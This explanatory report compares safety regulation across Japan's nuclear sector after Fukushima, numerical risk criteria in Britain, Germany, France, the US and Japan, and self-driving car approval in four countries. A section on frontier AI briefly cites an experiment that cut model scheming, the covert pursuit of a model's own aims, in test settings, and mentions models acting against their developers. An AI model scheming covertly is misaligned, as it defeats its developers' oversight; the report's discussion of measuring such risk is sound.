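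This avoids unnecessary stoppages, but it makes the safety argument harder to make. The excavator's maker has to show that the tag, the radio link and the software will all work, and that the machine stops if one of them fails, whereas a fence works without data. Kabe accepts that some accidents will still happen after designers have done their part, and thinks insurance should compensate the victims.

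### The nuclear safety myth

Japanese utilities and officials assured the public that nuclear plants were safe, and many of them came to believe that a severe accident could not happen in Japan. Critics call this the "safety myth". It discouraged preparation because each new precaution implied that the plant had not been safe enough before. A utility that built a higher sea wall or rehearsed a large evacuation might alarm the neighbours and help people who were suing to close the plant. The Japan Economic Foundation says officials and utilities were reluctant to announce risks because they feared a public outcry.

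In 1992 the Nuclear Safety Commission, a government advisory body, judged a severe accident practically inconceivable. It still encouraged utilities to prepare for one, and the industry ministry asked them to do so through administrative guidance, so preparation remained voluntary. When the utilities did prepare, they considered failures inside the plant, such as a broken pump, but not earthquakes or tsunamis.

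On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off external power to Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The site stood about 10 metres above the sea, and the tsunami that followed flooded it to a level of 14 metres. Most of the emergency power failed, three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. A government panel, the Investigation Committee on the Accident, concluded in July 2012 that TEPCO and the government had failed to see the danger as real because they were "bound by a myth of nuclear safety" (quoted in Rappler's *Japan, TEPCO ignored nuclear accident risks*).

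### What the parliamentary inquiry found

Japan's parliament appointed its own commission on the Fukushima accident, NAIIC, chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa. It interviewed 1,167 people and had the legal power to demand documents. In 2012 NAIIC called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

In 1993, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission decided that plants need not prepare for a long loss of all alternating current, on the grounds that it was unlikely and the plants could withstand it. According to NAIIC's Japanese digest, the Nuclear Safety Commission had asked the utilities themselves to write the justification for exempting their plants.

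Later warnings had little effect. In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission tightened its earthquake guidelines, and the nuclear regulator, NISA, told utilities to check their plants against them. TEPCO promised its final report for June 2009 but internally put it off until January 2016. It did none of the necessary reinforcement on the three reactors that later melted down, and NISA tolerated the delay because it regarded the work as voluntary. By 2006 both TEPCO and NISA also knew that a tsunami higher than the site could cut off all power, but NISA gave no clear instructions.

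NAIIC called this regulatory capture, meaning that the regulator had come to serve the companies it was supposed to control. TEPCO had more technical knowledge than NISA, and NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. TEPCO also feared that new rules would force it to shut reactors down and would undermine its past claims in court. Japan had much less litigation than the United States, but the fear of losing a case still made it harder for TEPCO to admit that its plant needed improvement. Regulators also had a reason to resist new rules, because they had approved the plants.

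*Lessons From Fukushima* compares four inquiries and reports that they largely agreed on these findings of poor preparation, weak oversight and the lack of a safety culture, although TEPCO's own inquiry differed on some points.

### The new regulator

In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which is outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, replaced NISA. Its July 2013 standards made measures against severe accidents compulsory. The NRA can also apply new standards to existing reactors, a practice called backfitting, which NAIIC had recommended. In 2024 it refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because the operator of the Tsuruga plant, which now bore the burden of proof, could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor.

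In *Conclusion*, which closes a ten-year review first published in Japanese in 2021, Suzuki (2026) argues that the safety myth has nevertheless returned in a new form. Suzuki calls the new system "homework" regulation, under which the NRA sets demanding tasks, the utilities complete them, and the public concludes that the plants are safe. But the tasks cover only the dangers the NRA has thought of, and TEPCO executives told the review that once a plant met the requirements, neither companies nor the regulator saw a need to do more. Suzuki would prefer the NRA to set objectives and let operators decide how to meet them, much as in Britain.

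The NRA's independence has also made it harder for utilities to suggest improvements. Shunichi Tanaka, its first chairman, insisted that all discussions with them be public because closed meetings would arouse suspicion. Suzuki replies that a utility the public distrusts can hardly ask for a better rule in public. George Apostolakis, a former American nuclear commissioner, told the review that the NRA had isolated itself and was "killing the industry" with expensive demands.

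Suzuki is right that a list of requirements can never cover every danger. But he presents American nuclear regulation as a model of setting objectives, although it also contains many fixed limits. Before 2011, Japan also left precautions against severe accidents to its utilities, which did too little. Such a system needs a regulator that can reject poor arguments, and NISA had shown little of that ability. From August 2020 to March 2021, an NRA study team discussed how a regulator might encourage continuous improvement and get operators to face new knowledge about their plants.

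### Culture or institutions

In his preface to NAIIC's English summary, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, Kurokawa called the accident "Made in Japan" and attributed it to obedience, reluctance to question authority, groupism and insularity. He added that the result might well have been the same with other Japanese people in the same positions.

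In his Japanese preface, instead of giving this list, he blamed nearly fifty years of one-party rule, lifetime employment, promotion by seniority, and a mindset that took them for granted. Officials and managers who had spent their careers in one organisation learned to follow precedent and protect that organisation. This is still partly a cultural explanation, but parliament or employers could change the institutions he named. According to the English edition, the Japanese version prevails if they differ.

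The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected in the *Financial Times* in July 2012 that blaming culture lets the people responsible escape blame. Other countries have had related problems, though a 2012 opinion piece in Common Dreams went too far in arguing that nuclear regulators are captured all over the world. According to the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, international experts blamed the Chernobyl disaster on poor safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. Science 2.0's *Fukushima Report Questions US Nuclear Safety Culture* (2014) reports that the Academies' committee on Fukushima was divided about the American regulator.

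TEPCO's conduct doesn't fit the idea of obedience well, and regulators deferred to the company more than the reverse. TEPCO admitted to falsifying reports to regulators in 29 cases between 1988 and 1998, and it lobbied hard against new rules.

The Onagawa plant, owned by Tohoku Electric, was closer to the epicentre of the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi, which belonged to another Japanese utility. Onagawa's planners had built it almost 15 metres above the sea, partly because Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president of the company, had insisted on protection against a large tsunami. The wave reached about 13 metres, and all three reactors shut down safely. The two companies had the same national culture and regulator, so those factors cannot fully explain why only one plant melted down. Decisions by particular companies, and by people such as Hirai, also mattered.

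National habits may still have made it harder for engineers at TEPCO or NISA to object, but NAIIC could not show how much harder because it did not compare Japanese engineers with foreign ones in similar jobs. Its seven recommendations concern parliamentary oversight, crisis management, help for residents, supervision of the utilities, a new regulator, revised laws and further independent inquiries, and none of them requires the Japanese character to change first.

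## How safe is safe enough, in numbers

Most engineers who argue that a machine is safe cite a standard or what an inspector will accept, and never name an acceptable risk of death. But several regulators of reactors and railways have set a figure for the yearly risk of death that a machine may impose on one person. For a member of the public, the figures range from 1 in 10,000 in Britain to about 1 in 2 million in the United States. Much of the gap arises because regulators use the figures for different purposes.

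### The British limits

The British figures came out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. The inquiry's inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that HSE publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable, and HSE did so in 1988, working largely from accident statistics. Only a few groups of workers, such as fishermen and divers, had a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year, so HSE made that the limit for workers. It set the limit for the public ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000, which was close to the average risk of dying on the roads. HSE called a risk of 1 in a million broadly acceptable because it was tiny compared with the other dangers of life.

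The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has since taken over the regulation of reactors from HSE. It keeps all three figures in the July 2026 draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*. Because the figures come from "actual industrial information", ONR wants operators to compare them with a best estimate of the risk rather than a deliberately pessimistic one.

Between the upper and lower limits, the operator must keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). An old plant may exceed the upper limit for a time if its operator shows that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term. Inspectors then look for a plan to reduce the risk and may consider closing the plant. Below 1 in a million, inspectors should stop asking for improvements. The figures guide inspectors and have no legal force.

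A limit on the risk to one person does not distinguish a hundred separate deaths from a hundred deaths at once. ONR therefore also has a guideline that accidents killing 100 or more people should together happen less than once in 100,000 years at any site. The higher the radiation dose an accident causes outside the site, the less often ONR allows it to happen. Accidents causing 0.1 to 1 millisievert may happen up to once a year, but those causing more than 1,000 millisieverts only once in 10,000 years. The German Constitutional Court had expressed the same idea without numbers in the Kalkar case.

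### German and French railway criteria

The European railway standard EN 50126, first published in 1999, describes three national ways to decide whether a risk is acceptable, including ALARP and the German method, minimum endogenous mortality. The German method starts from the death rate of the safest age group, children between 5 and 15. EN 50126 puts their yearly risk of dying from technical causes, such as machines and transport but not illness, at 2 in 10,000. A new railway should not noticeably raise this risk. EN 50126 assumes that a person encounters up to 20 technical systems and divides the risk by 20, which gives 1 in 100,000 a year for each system.

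Both inputs are uncertain. The figure of 20 systems is an assumption, and German children of that age now die from all causes at a rate of roughly 1 in 10,000 a year, half the rate assumed for technical causes alone. The criterion is easy to apply, though, and once a railway meets it, the maker need do no more, however cheap a further improvement would be.

The French criterion, *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), requires a new system to be at least as safe as a comparable existing one. The word "overall" lets the designer trade one risk against another, for example by accepting slightly more risk at the doors in return for fewer collisions. The criterion needs no absolute limit on risk, but applying it requires reliable accident records from a comparable system.

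### Nuclear goals in the United States and Japan

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, adopted its safety goals in August 1986, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island. For an average person living within a mile of a reactor, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the reactor should be at most 0.1 per cent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. Americans then had a yearly risk of about 5 in 10,000 of dying in an accident and 2 in 1,000 of dying of cancer, so the goals amount to yearly limits of about 1 in 2 million for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for fatal cancer.

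The NRC set safety goals that reactors should add no significant risk to their neighbours' lives, but it did not make meeting them a condition for a licence. This risk depends partly on the wind and on how quickly people leave, so it is laborious to calculate. Engineers therefore often use a substitute goal, that a reactor core should be damaged at most once in 10,000 reactor-years.

In Japan, an expert committee of the Nuclear Safety Commission proposed in 2003 that a person near a nuclear plant should face no more than about a 1 in a million chance a year of dying from an accident there. It applied this figure separately to deaths from acute radiation sickness and from later cancer. The Commission never formally adopted the proposal.

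The Fukushima accident exposed a gap in this approach. Radiation killed few people, if any, but the accident led to a mass evacuation, which a goal based only on deaths doesn't measure. In April 2013 the new regulator, the NRA, added a goal for contamination. Excluding terrorist attacks, an accident that releases more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, roughly a hundredth of the Fukushima release, should happen at most once in a million reactor-years.

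### One measure under every criterion

Suppose a plant exposes each of its 100,000 neighbours to a yearly risk of death of 8 in a million. A safety measure costing £40 million would cut this to 3 in a million for 20 years. The reduction of 5 in a million, multiplied by 100,000 people and 20 years, comes to 10 expected deaths prevented. British transport economists value the prevention of a death at a little over £2 million, which reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks to themselves. At £2 million each, the benefit is £20 million, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the measure.

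Under ALARP, the owner may refuse only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Inspectors who follow HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* divide the cost by the benefit and compare the result, here 2, with a disproportion factor. HSE has no formula for the factor, but its nuclear specialists start from rules of thumb that HSE gave the Sizewell inquiry: up to 3 for workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

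With a factor of 3, the owner has to pay for the measure. A factor of 2 fits these neighbours better, and the measure costs exactly twice its undiscounted benefit, so discounting could decide the matter. HSE allows owners to discount future health benefits by at most 1.5 per cent a year. Discounting at that rate reduces the benefit to about £17 million and raises the ratio of cost to benefit to 2.3, so the owner could refuse. If the deaths were from cancer, however, HSE would double their value. The undiscounted benefit would then equal the cost, and even ordinary cost-benefit analysis would no longer reject the measure.

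| Criterion | Yearly limit for one person | At 8 in a million | At 3 in a million | Must the owner pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cost-benefit analysis | None | Not relevant | Not relevant | No, costs are twice the benefits |
| British limits with ALARP | 100 in a million, with 1 in a million broadly acceptable | Tolerable if ALARP | Tolerable if ALARP | Yes with a factor of 3; borderline with 2 |
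| Minimum endogenous mortality | 10 in a million | Met | Met | No |
| "Overall at least as good" | Risk of a comparable existing system | Depends on that system | Depends on that system | Only if the existing system is safer |
| US goal for prompt deaths | About 0.5 in a million | Not met | Not met | The measure is not enough to meet the goal |
| Japanese proposal of 2003 | About 1 in a million | Not met | Not met | The measure is not enough to meet the goal |
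| German "state of the art" clause | None | Not relevant | Not relevant | Probably, if comparable plants use it and leading experts consider it necessary |

The last row is closer to British practice than it looks. HSE does not let an owner use cost-benefit analysis to avoid established good practice, unless the alternative is clearly at least as effective. If most similar plants already had the measure, a British inspector would probably demand it, giving little weight to the ratio.

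The same arithmetic can put a low value on preventing a disaster. In HSE's example, an explosion at a plant with 25 years left to run would kill 20 people and injure 340, and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. At 2003 values, eliminating that risk is worth only £9,283. Even if the company had to spend up to 10 times that, the limit would be about £93,000.

### Attempts to loosen the tests

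The British government is reconsidering how the nuclear industry uses these criteria. In November 2025 a government-appointed taskforce proposed replacing gross disproportion with plain proportionality. According to Nail (2025), this change would matter well beyond the nuclear industry. If proportionate means that costs should not exceed benefits, the owner in the example could keep the £40 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) also argues in its summary that the government, not individual regulators, must define what risk is tolerable.

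UK ministers replied in March 2026 with *Building our nuclear nation*. They left HSE's numerical limits unchanged but promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law, and asked an expert panel to consider whether risks below the broadly acceptable level should normally count as ALARP automatically. Their main example of excessive caution was a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites. The average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources.

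The panel was due to report by June 2026. At the end of September, the clarification of the risk definitions was more than 90 days late, according to an analysis described in Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026). The government still expects to complete all its reforms by the end of 2027, subject to legislation, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026).

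The NRC has gone further by proposing to abolish a fifty-year-old requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", which obliges companies to go below the legal dose limits where they can. Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, quotes the radiation health physicist Emily Caffrey, who thought the principle fair but said that in practice it had forced companies into ever stricter measures. Without the requirement, an American operator could stop reducing doses at the legal limit, as a German railway engineer can stop reducing risk at the limit set by minimum endogenous mortality.

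### Numbers that do not transfer

HSE has given two slightly different accounts of how widely its limits apply. In the revised version of its 1988 document, which ONR still publishes, HSE explained that other industries were adopting its approach but not necessarily "precisely the same limits", because people tolerate some risks more readily than others. In the preface to *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE reported that those it consulted had accepted that the framework applied universally. Together, these accounts probably mean that the three regions of risk transfer easily, but the boundaries between them must be justified afresh.

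*Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, an industry paper by the consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, notes how widely industry uses HSE's 2001 document. One easy mistake is to compare the limit of 1 in 10,000 with the risk from a single accident scenario, although HSE meant it for a person's total risk from the plant. Ten scenarios that each just met the limit would together add up to ten times the limit.

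Other criteria depend on assumptions that hold only in their own industry. The American goals concern people who live near a reactor, and no comparable group lives near a car or a medical device. The Japanese caesium limit has no meaning outside nuclear power. The worker's limit of 1 in 1,000 assumes that people know the danger and are paid to face it. The requirement that a machine be at least as good as its predecessor cannot apply to a machine without one.

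### Frontier AI without a failure rate

Applying any of the numerical criteria requires an estimate of how often the system will cause a death. Engineers have failure rates for a reactor's pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable rates for the ways a frontier AI model might help someone make a biological weapon or act against its developer's intentions.

Testing alone cannot supply these numbers. If a harmful act never occurs in 3,000 independent trials, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that it occurs less than about once in 1,000 trials. That is almost no reassurance for a model that handles millions of requests a day. The trials would also have to resemble real use, which includes people who deliberately search for the requests that the testers missed.

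Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, mention an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research reduced the rate of scheming, a model's covert pursuit of its own aims, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent in artificial test situations. To turn these rates into a yearly risk, one would have to know how often such situations arise in use and how often scheming does serious harm.

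Criteria for individual risk also fail for a disaster that kills everyone at once. If its probability were 1 in 100,000 a year, each person's risk would just satisfy minimum endogenous mortality, yet the expected toll would be about 80,000 deaths a year worldwide. EN 50126 sets a stricter limit for accidents with more than 100 deaths, but that limit was designed for railways.

Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity in the risk assessment would appear to be infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases the problem, because a developer may stop reducing risk when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. It is hard to see how this works, since no cost is disproportionate to reducing the risk of infinite harm, and the developer could therefore never stop.

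ALARP gives a finite answer only if the loss has a finite value. If we count only the eight billion people now alive and value each life at £2 million, eliminating a one-in-a-million annual risk of killing everyone is worth £16 billion a year. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to accept costs of up to £160 billion a year. But if the true risk were one in a billion, that limit would fall to £160 million. Experts could easily disagree by that much, so the result depends mostly on the probability the analyst assumes.

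### Capability thresholds

Developers have largely avoided the problem by setting capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do instead of how much harm to expect from it. In OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology, which triggers stronger safeguards, if it could meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training to create a known biological threat. Testers can investigate such a capability directly by giving the model laboratory problems or comparing people who use it with people who do not.

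The result may still be unclear. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter protections against misuse for weapons because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, though it had not established that it had. Anthropic placed the burden of proof on itself, much as British law places it on an employer.

Feakins and colleagues compare these levels with the safety integrity levels that engineers assign to protective systems. Suppose a dangerous pressure builds up in a tank once in ten years, and the company will tolerate a burst once in 5,000 years. The protective valve must then reduce the risk by a factor of 500, so it may fail at most once in 500 demands. Under the international standard IEC 61508, this corresponds to level 2, which covers failure rates between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 demands. The engineer derives the level from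 a tolerable risk and can then look up how reliable the valve must be. An AI developer's level indicates how capable the model is, but the developer has usually specified neither the tolerable risk nor how often the safeguards may fail.

Capability is also only one cause of risk. A moderately capable model with a hundred million users may do more damage than a more capable one that only a few hundred vetted researchers use. A threshold fixed in advance doesn't reflect how many people use a model, who they are, or whether hospitals and software companies have since improved their defences.

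### Proposals for explicit risk thresholds

Several researchers therefore want developers to state the risk they are willing to impose. In 2024, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung suggested a compromise in which developers would use risk thresholds to set their capability thresholds, but would rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions until risk estimates became more reliable.

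In 2025 Siméon Campos and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, proposed a procedure closer to the one for the pressure tank. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and a severity, then uses it to work out which capability level triggers action and how strong the safeguards must be. Suppose the tolerance is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and analysts think an unprotected model would raise that chance to 1 in 100. The safeguards would then have to prevent 99 in 100 attacks. Deepika Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, also argued in 2025 for thresholds with a margin of safety, so that developers act before a model reaches the intolerable level.

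In May 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a highly advanced system before they build it, as Arthur Compton had reportedly done for the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The precedent is weaker than it sounds. Compton's figure of about three in a million comes from a 1959 magazine interview, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, insisted that ignition was impossible. Bethe could argue from known physics, but AI researchers have no comparably strong theory of what a more capable model will do.

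The most serious objection to all these proposals is that the estimates would rest mainly on expert judgement. The *Reactor Safety Study* used data on real components and still badly understated its uncertainty. A developer would also calculate its own risk and could choose convenient assumptions. HSE's guidance for ordinary plants suggests how a regulator might respond. If an input could be wrong by a factor of three, and the ratio of a measure's cost to its benefit exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that, the owner has not made a compelling case against the measure. The inputs for AI may be wrong by a factor of a thousand, so a developer could hardly ever use such a calculation to justify leaving out a safeguard.

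Feakins and colleagues think that regulators, users and developers all need a part in deciding how much residual risk to tolerate. They add that engineers can derive safety requirements for cars from established standards, but that frontier AI has no such standards. The choice becomes harder with several developers, because ten companies that each stay within the same limit may together create ten times the risk. The railway standard divided its total among 20 systems, but nobody has agreed on a total for AI.

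Yet anyone who sets a capability threshold has already made a judgement about risk, and outsiders cannot examine that judgement without a number. A rough estimate may also be good enough to compare two safeguards, even if it cannot prove that a model is safe. The NRC drew this distinction for reactors in 1979. For the worst accidents, ONR now expects an operator to show that a large or early release of radioactive material is either physically impossible or extremely unlikely "with a high degree of confidence". To show that a release is extremely unlikely, the operator needs evidence of several independent layers of protection as well as a low calculated frequency.

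## Self-driving cars argued in four countries

Self-driving cars crash often enough for engineers to count the crashes, which makes them easier to judge than frontier AI, but deaths are too rare to show quickly how safe the cars are. About one person dies for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was no more deadly than human drivers. A company that changes the software may have to start counting again, so regulators need some other argument for safety before the cars go on public roads.

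Britain, Germany, the United States and Japan all face this problem with nearly the same product, a car with software trained on data to recognise other road users. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as is possible in safety regulation, although the four governments were negotiating common UN rules while they wrote their own.

Most of these rules use the automation levels defined by SAE International, an engineers' association. A Level 3 system drives by itself in certain conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system does not need a person to take over within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and speeds its maker designed it for.

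### Britain's careful and competent driver

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary may authorise a car as self-driving if it can drive itself safely and legally. The government must write a statement of safety principles to guide that decision. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes roads safer overall.

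"Careful and competent" is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. British courts already judge careless driving against a competent and careful driver. But the Act sets its standard by comparing the car with a human driver, not by whether a further precaution would be grossly disproportionate. This makes it closer to the French railway criterion, "overall at least as good", than to ALARP.

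As long as a car is authorised, a company is responsible for how it drives. If nobody on board has to be ready to take over, a licensed operator must also oversee the journeys. A company that hides or falsifies safety information commits a crime, and the Act provides for inspectors who investigate accidents to learn from them.

Much of this still depends on secondary legislation. In July, Gardner (2026) wrote in *UN Automated Driving Regulation* that the government had not yet developed the detailed rules on authorisation, operator licensing and monitoring.

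### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany legalised Level 4 driving with a law in 2021 and added the technical details in an ordinance in 2022. The maker applies to the Federal Motor Transport Authority for an operating permit and must show that the car meets the listed requirements. A state authority then decides whether the proposed operating area is suitable. The car's owner must check it every day before it sets off and carry out a full inspection every 90 days.

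The law also requires a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the car off remotely and approve unusual manoeuvres. For example, if a fallen tree blocks the lane and the car could pass only by crossing a solid line, it must stop safely and propose a route, which the supervisor can accept or refuse. As issued in 2022, the ordinance reserved this job for engineers and certified technicians. *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites an ISO standard that also requires some human interaction before a car that has brought itself to a safe stop may resume driving.

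German makers can also use European type approval, in which an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Under the relevant European Union regulation, performance requirements and tests are not enough for such complex systems. The maker must also document that the system poses no unreasonable risk and have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards. Approval authorities or their technical services, such as the TÜV companies, assess whether the maker meets these requirements. The European rules therefore already required something like a safety case, though German inspectors still had detailed specifications to check the car against.

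### American permits and crash reports

American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards that assume a human driver. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rules that nine states and the District of Columbia have added for automated vehicles. Georgia and North Carolina require little beyond registration, insurance and compliance with existing law. Arizona and Washington also require companies to submit a plan for dealing with the police, certify their compliance to the state and report crashes. California, Pennsylvania, Texas and the District of Columbia require a permit before a self-driving car can drive.

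Permit rules differ widely even within the United States. A company that wants to carry passengers in California needs permission from two agencies, and the state distinguishes between tests with a safety driver, tests without one and commercial service. Texas introduced its permit requirement only in September 2025 and asks for much less. The District of Columbia still requires a person behind the wheel. Wyoming only encourages companies to notify officials in advance.

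The federal government regulates the cars mainly after they are on the road. Since 2021 companies have had to report crashes to NHTSA, which can then investigate and demand a recall. In 2026 NHTSA moved to renew the reporting scheme with lighter requirements. It was also working on safety requirements for how driverless cars behave in traffic, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

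An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 tested these controls. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it pulled over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits within a month, but federal regulators fined it $1.5 million only almost a year later. Pulling over is usually a safe response to a collision, and no federal official had examined Cruise's reasons for relying on it.

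A private American standard, UL 4600, does require such reasons. Underwriters Laboratories published it in 2020 for autonomous products, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. A company that follows it writes a safety case and has someone independent assess it. The standard sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no particular test, but it contains long lists of hazards and mistakes for engineers to consider. These lists partly answer Leveson's objection about confirmation bias, because they make engineers look for reasons why the car might be unsafe.

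UL 4600 also requires measurements that would reveal a false assumption after the car enters service. If a company assumes in its argument that the car can detect a pedestrian 60 metres away in rain, it has to keep checking whether the car can. Federal law does not require companies to follow the standard.

Congress has considered two bills that would require safety cases. On 22 May 2026 a House committee voted 62 to 2 for a transport bill that covers driverless trucks (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). The bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard requiring makers to show, in a documented safety case, that a truck drives at least as safely as a human. The SELF DRIVE Act, which covers driverless vehicles generally, also requires a safety case (BillTrack50, 2026, *SELF DRIVE Act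 of 2026*). It would override state laws and allow cars without steering wheels. It passed a subcommittee in February by 12 votes to 11, but by June the full committee had not reached a bipartisan agreement. In mid-November campaigners were still petitioning Democrats to abandon the transport bill (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

### Japan's foreseeable and preventable accidents

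Japan's transport ministry set its safety goal in its September 2018 guidelines. An automated car must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable injury accident within its operational design domain. This makes the Japanese ideal of zero accidents easier to defend, because the ministry can demand zero accidents of this kind without promising that nobody will be hurt.

The ministry checks the vehicle against its safety standards. Since April 2023 the operator of a Level 4 service has also needed a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, the body that oversees the police. The application describes the route, the conditions and what staff will do in an emergency. The commission consults the ministry and the local mayor before deciding. The operator also has to appoint a supervisor, who may work remotely.

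The first permit, in May 2023, went to a service in the town of Eiheiji, where small carts follow a guide wire along a former railway at up to 12 kilometres per hour. That October one of them touched a parked bicycle. Nobody was hurt, but the operator suspended the service for more than four months. The camera software had been trained on too few images of riderless bicycles. Even in this very cautious service, the planners had missed a hazard that is easy to foresee.

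| Country | What the company shows before driving | Who judges it | Main controls afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The car drives safely and legally, judged against the safety principles | Transport secretary | A named company stays responsible; inspectors investigate |
| Germany | The car meets technical requirements and the operating area is suitable | Federal authority for the car, state authority for the area | Owner's inspections and a technical supervisor |
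| United States | The car meets federal standards, on the maker's own certificate; some states add a permit | The maker, and state agencies where they require permits | Crash reports, recalls and lawsuits |
| Japan | The car meets ministry standards and the operator has an adequate plan | Transport ministry and prefectural commission | A supervisor; the commission can suspend the permit |

### Calculating whether a crash was preventable

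The Japanese test also appears in UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) quotes the regulation's central clause, under which the system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The regulation's guidance describes a model, proposed by Japan, of a competent and careful driver, which is used to decide what is preventable.

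In the model, the driver notices another car cutting in once that car has drifted 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 90 kilometres per hour (25 metres per second) on a dry motorway. A car in the next lane, travelling at a constant 54 kilometres per hour (15 metres per second), starts to move into its lane. The gap between them closes at 10 metres per second until the model driver brakes.

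| Phase | Duration | Closing speed at the end | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the risk | 0.4 s | 10 m/s | 4.0 m |
| Starting to brake | 0.75 s | 10 m/s | 7.5 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.6 s | 7.7 m/s | 5.5 m |
| Full braking | 1.0 s | 0 m/s | 3.9 m |
| Total | About 2.8 s | | About 21 m |

If the gap is 25 metres when the other car has drifted far enough to be noticed, the model driver avoids a collision with four metres to spare. The collision is therefore preventable, and an automated car that crashes in the same situation fails the test. If the gap is 15 metres, the model driver crashes too, so the collision does not count against the automated car under the regulation.

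The result depends heavily on the assumed driver. If the driver took another half-second to react, the necessary gap would rise to 26 metres and the crash at 25 metres would be excused. A human benchmark may also be too lenient, because a computer can react in less than 1.15 seconds and could avoid some crashes that the model driver cannot.

The regulation's main text therefore has a separate formula for the automated system, with a delay of only 0.35 seconds but gentler braking of 6 metres per second squared. Once the other car's wheel is 0.3 metres inside the lane, the system must avoid the collision if the time left before impact exceeds the closing speed in metres per second divided by 12, plus 0.35 seconds. Here that comes to about 1.2 seconds, or 12 metres. The duty applies only if the sideways movement was already visible for 0.72 seconds, during which the gap shrank by 7 metres. The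 two distances add up to 19 metres, close to the model driver's 21.

Such a formula suits a motorway, where nearly everything moves in the same direction, but it would be much harder to write one for a child who might step off a kerb. The 2025 paper says that regulations also contain soft requirements without strict metrics, for which the maker needs a convincing argument as well as test results. It still describes the question of which collisions a competent driver could prevent as an important research topic.

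### One UN text under two treaties

Regulators from several dozen countries write common vehicle rules through the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations. On 24 June 2026, the forum adopted the first global rules for systems that do all the driving. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum held two votes on identical requirements because countries belong to different treaties.

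Britain, Germany and Japan belong to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's type approvals. Their version, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the members six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

The United States voted under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. The forum's vote established that version, a Global Technical Regulation, but it has no legal force in a country until the government there adopts it. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member is expected to begin the adoption process and to explain why if it decides it cannot adopt the text.

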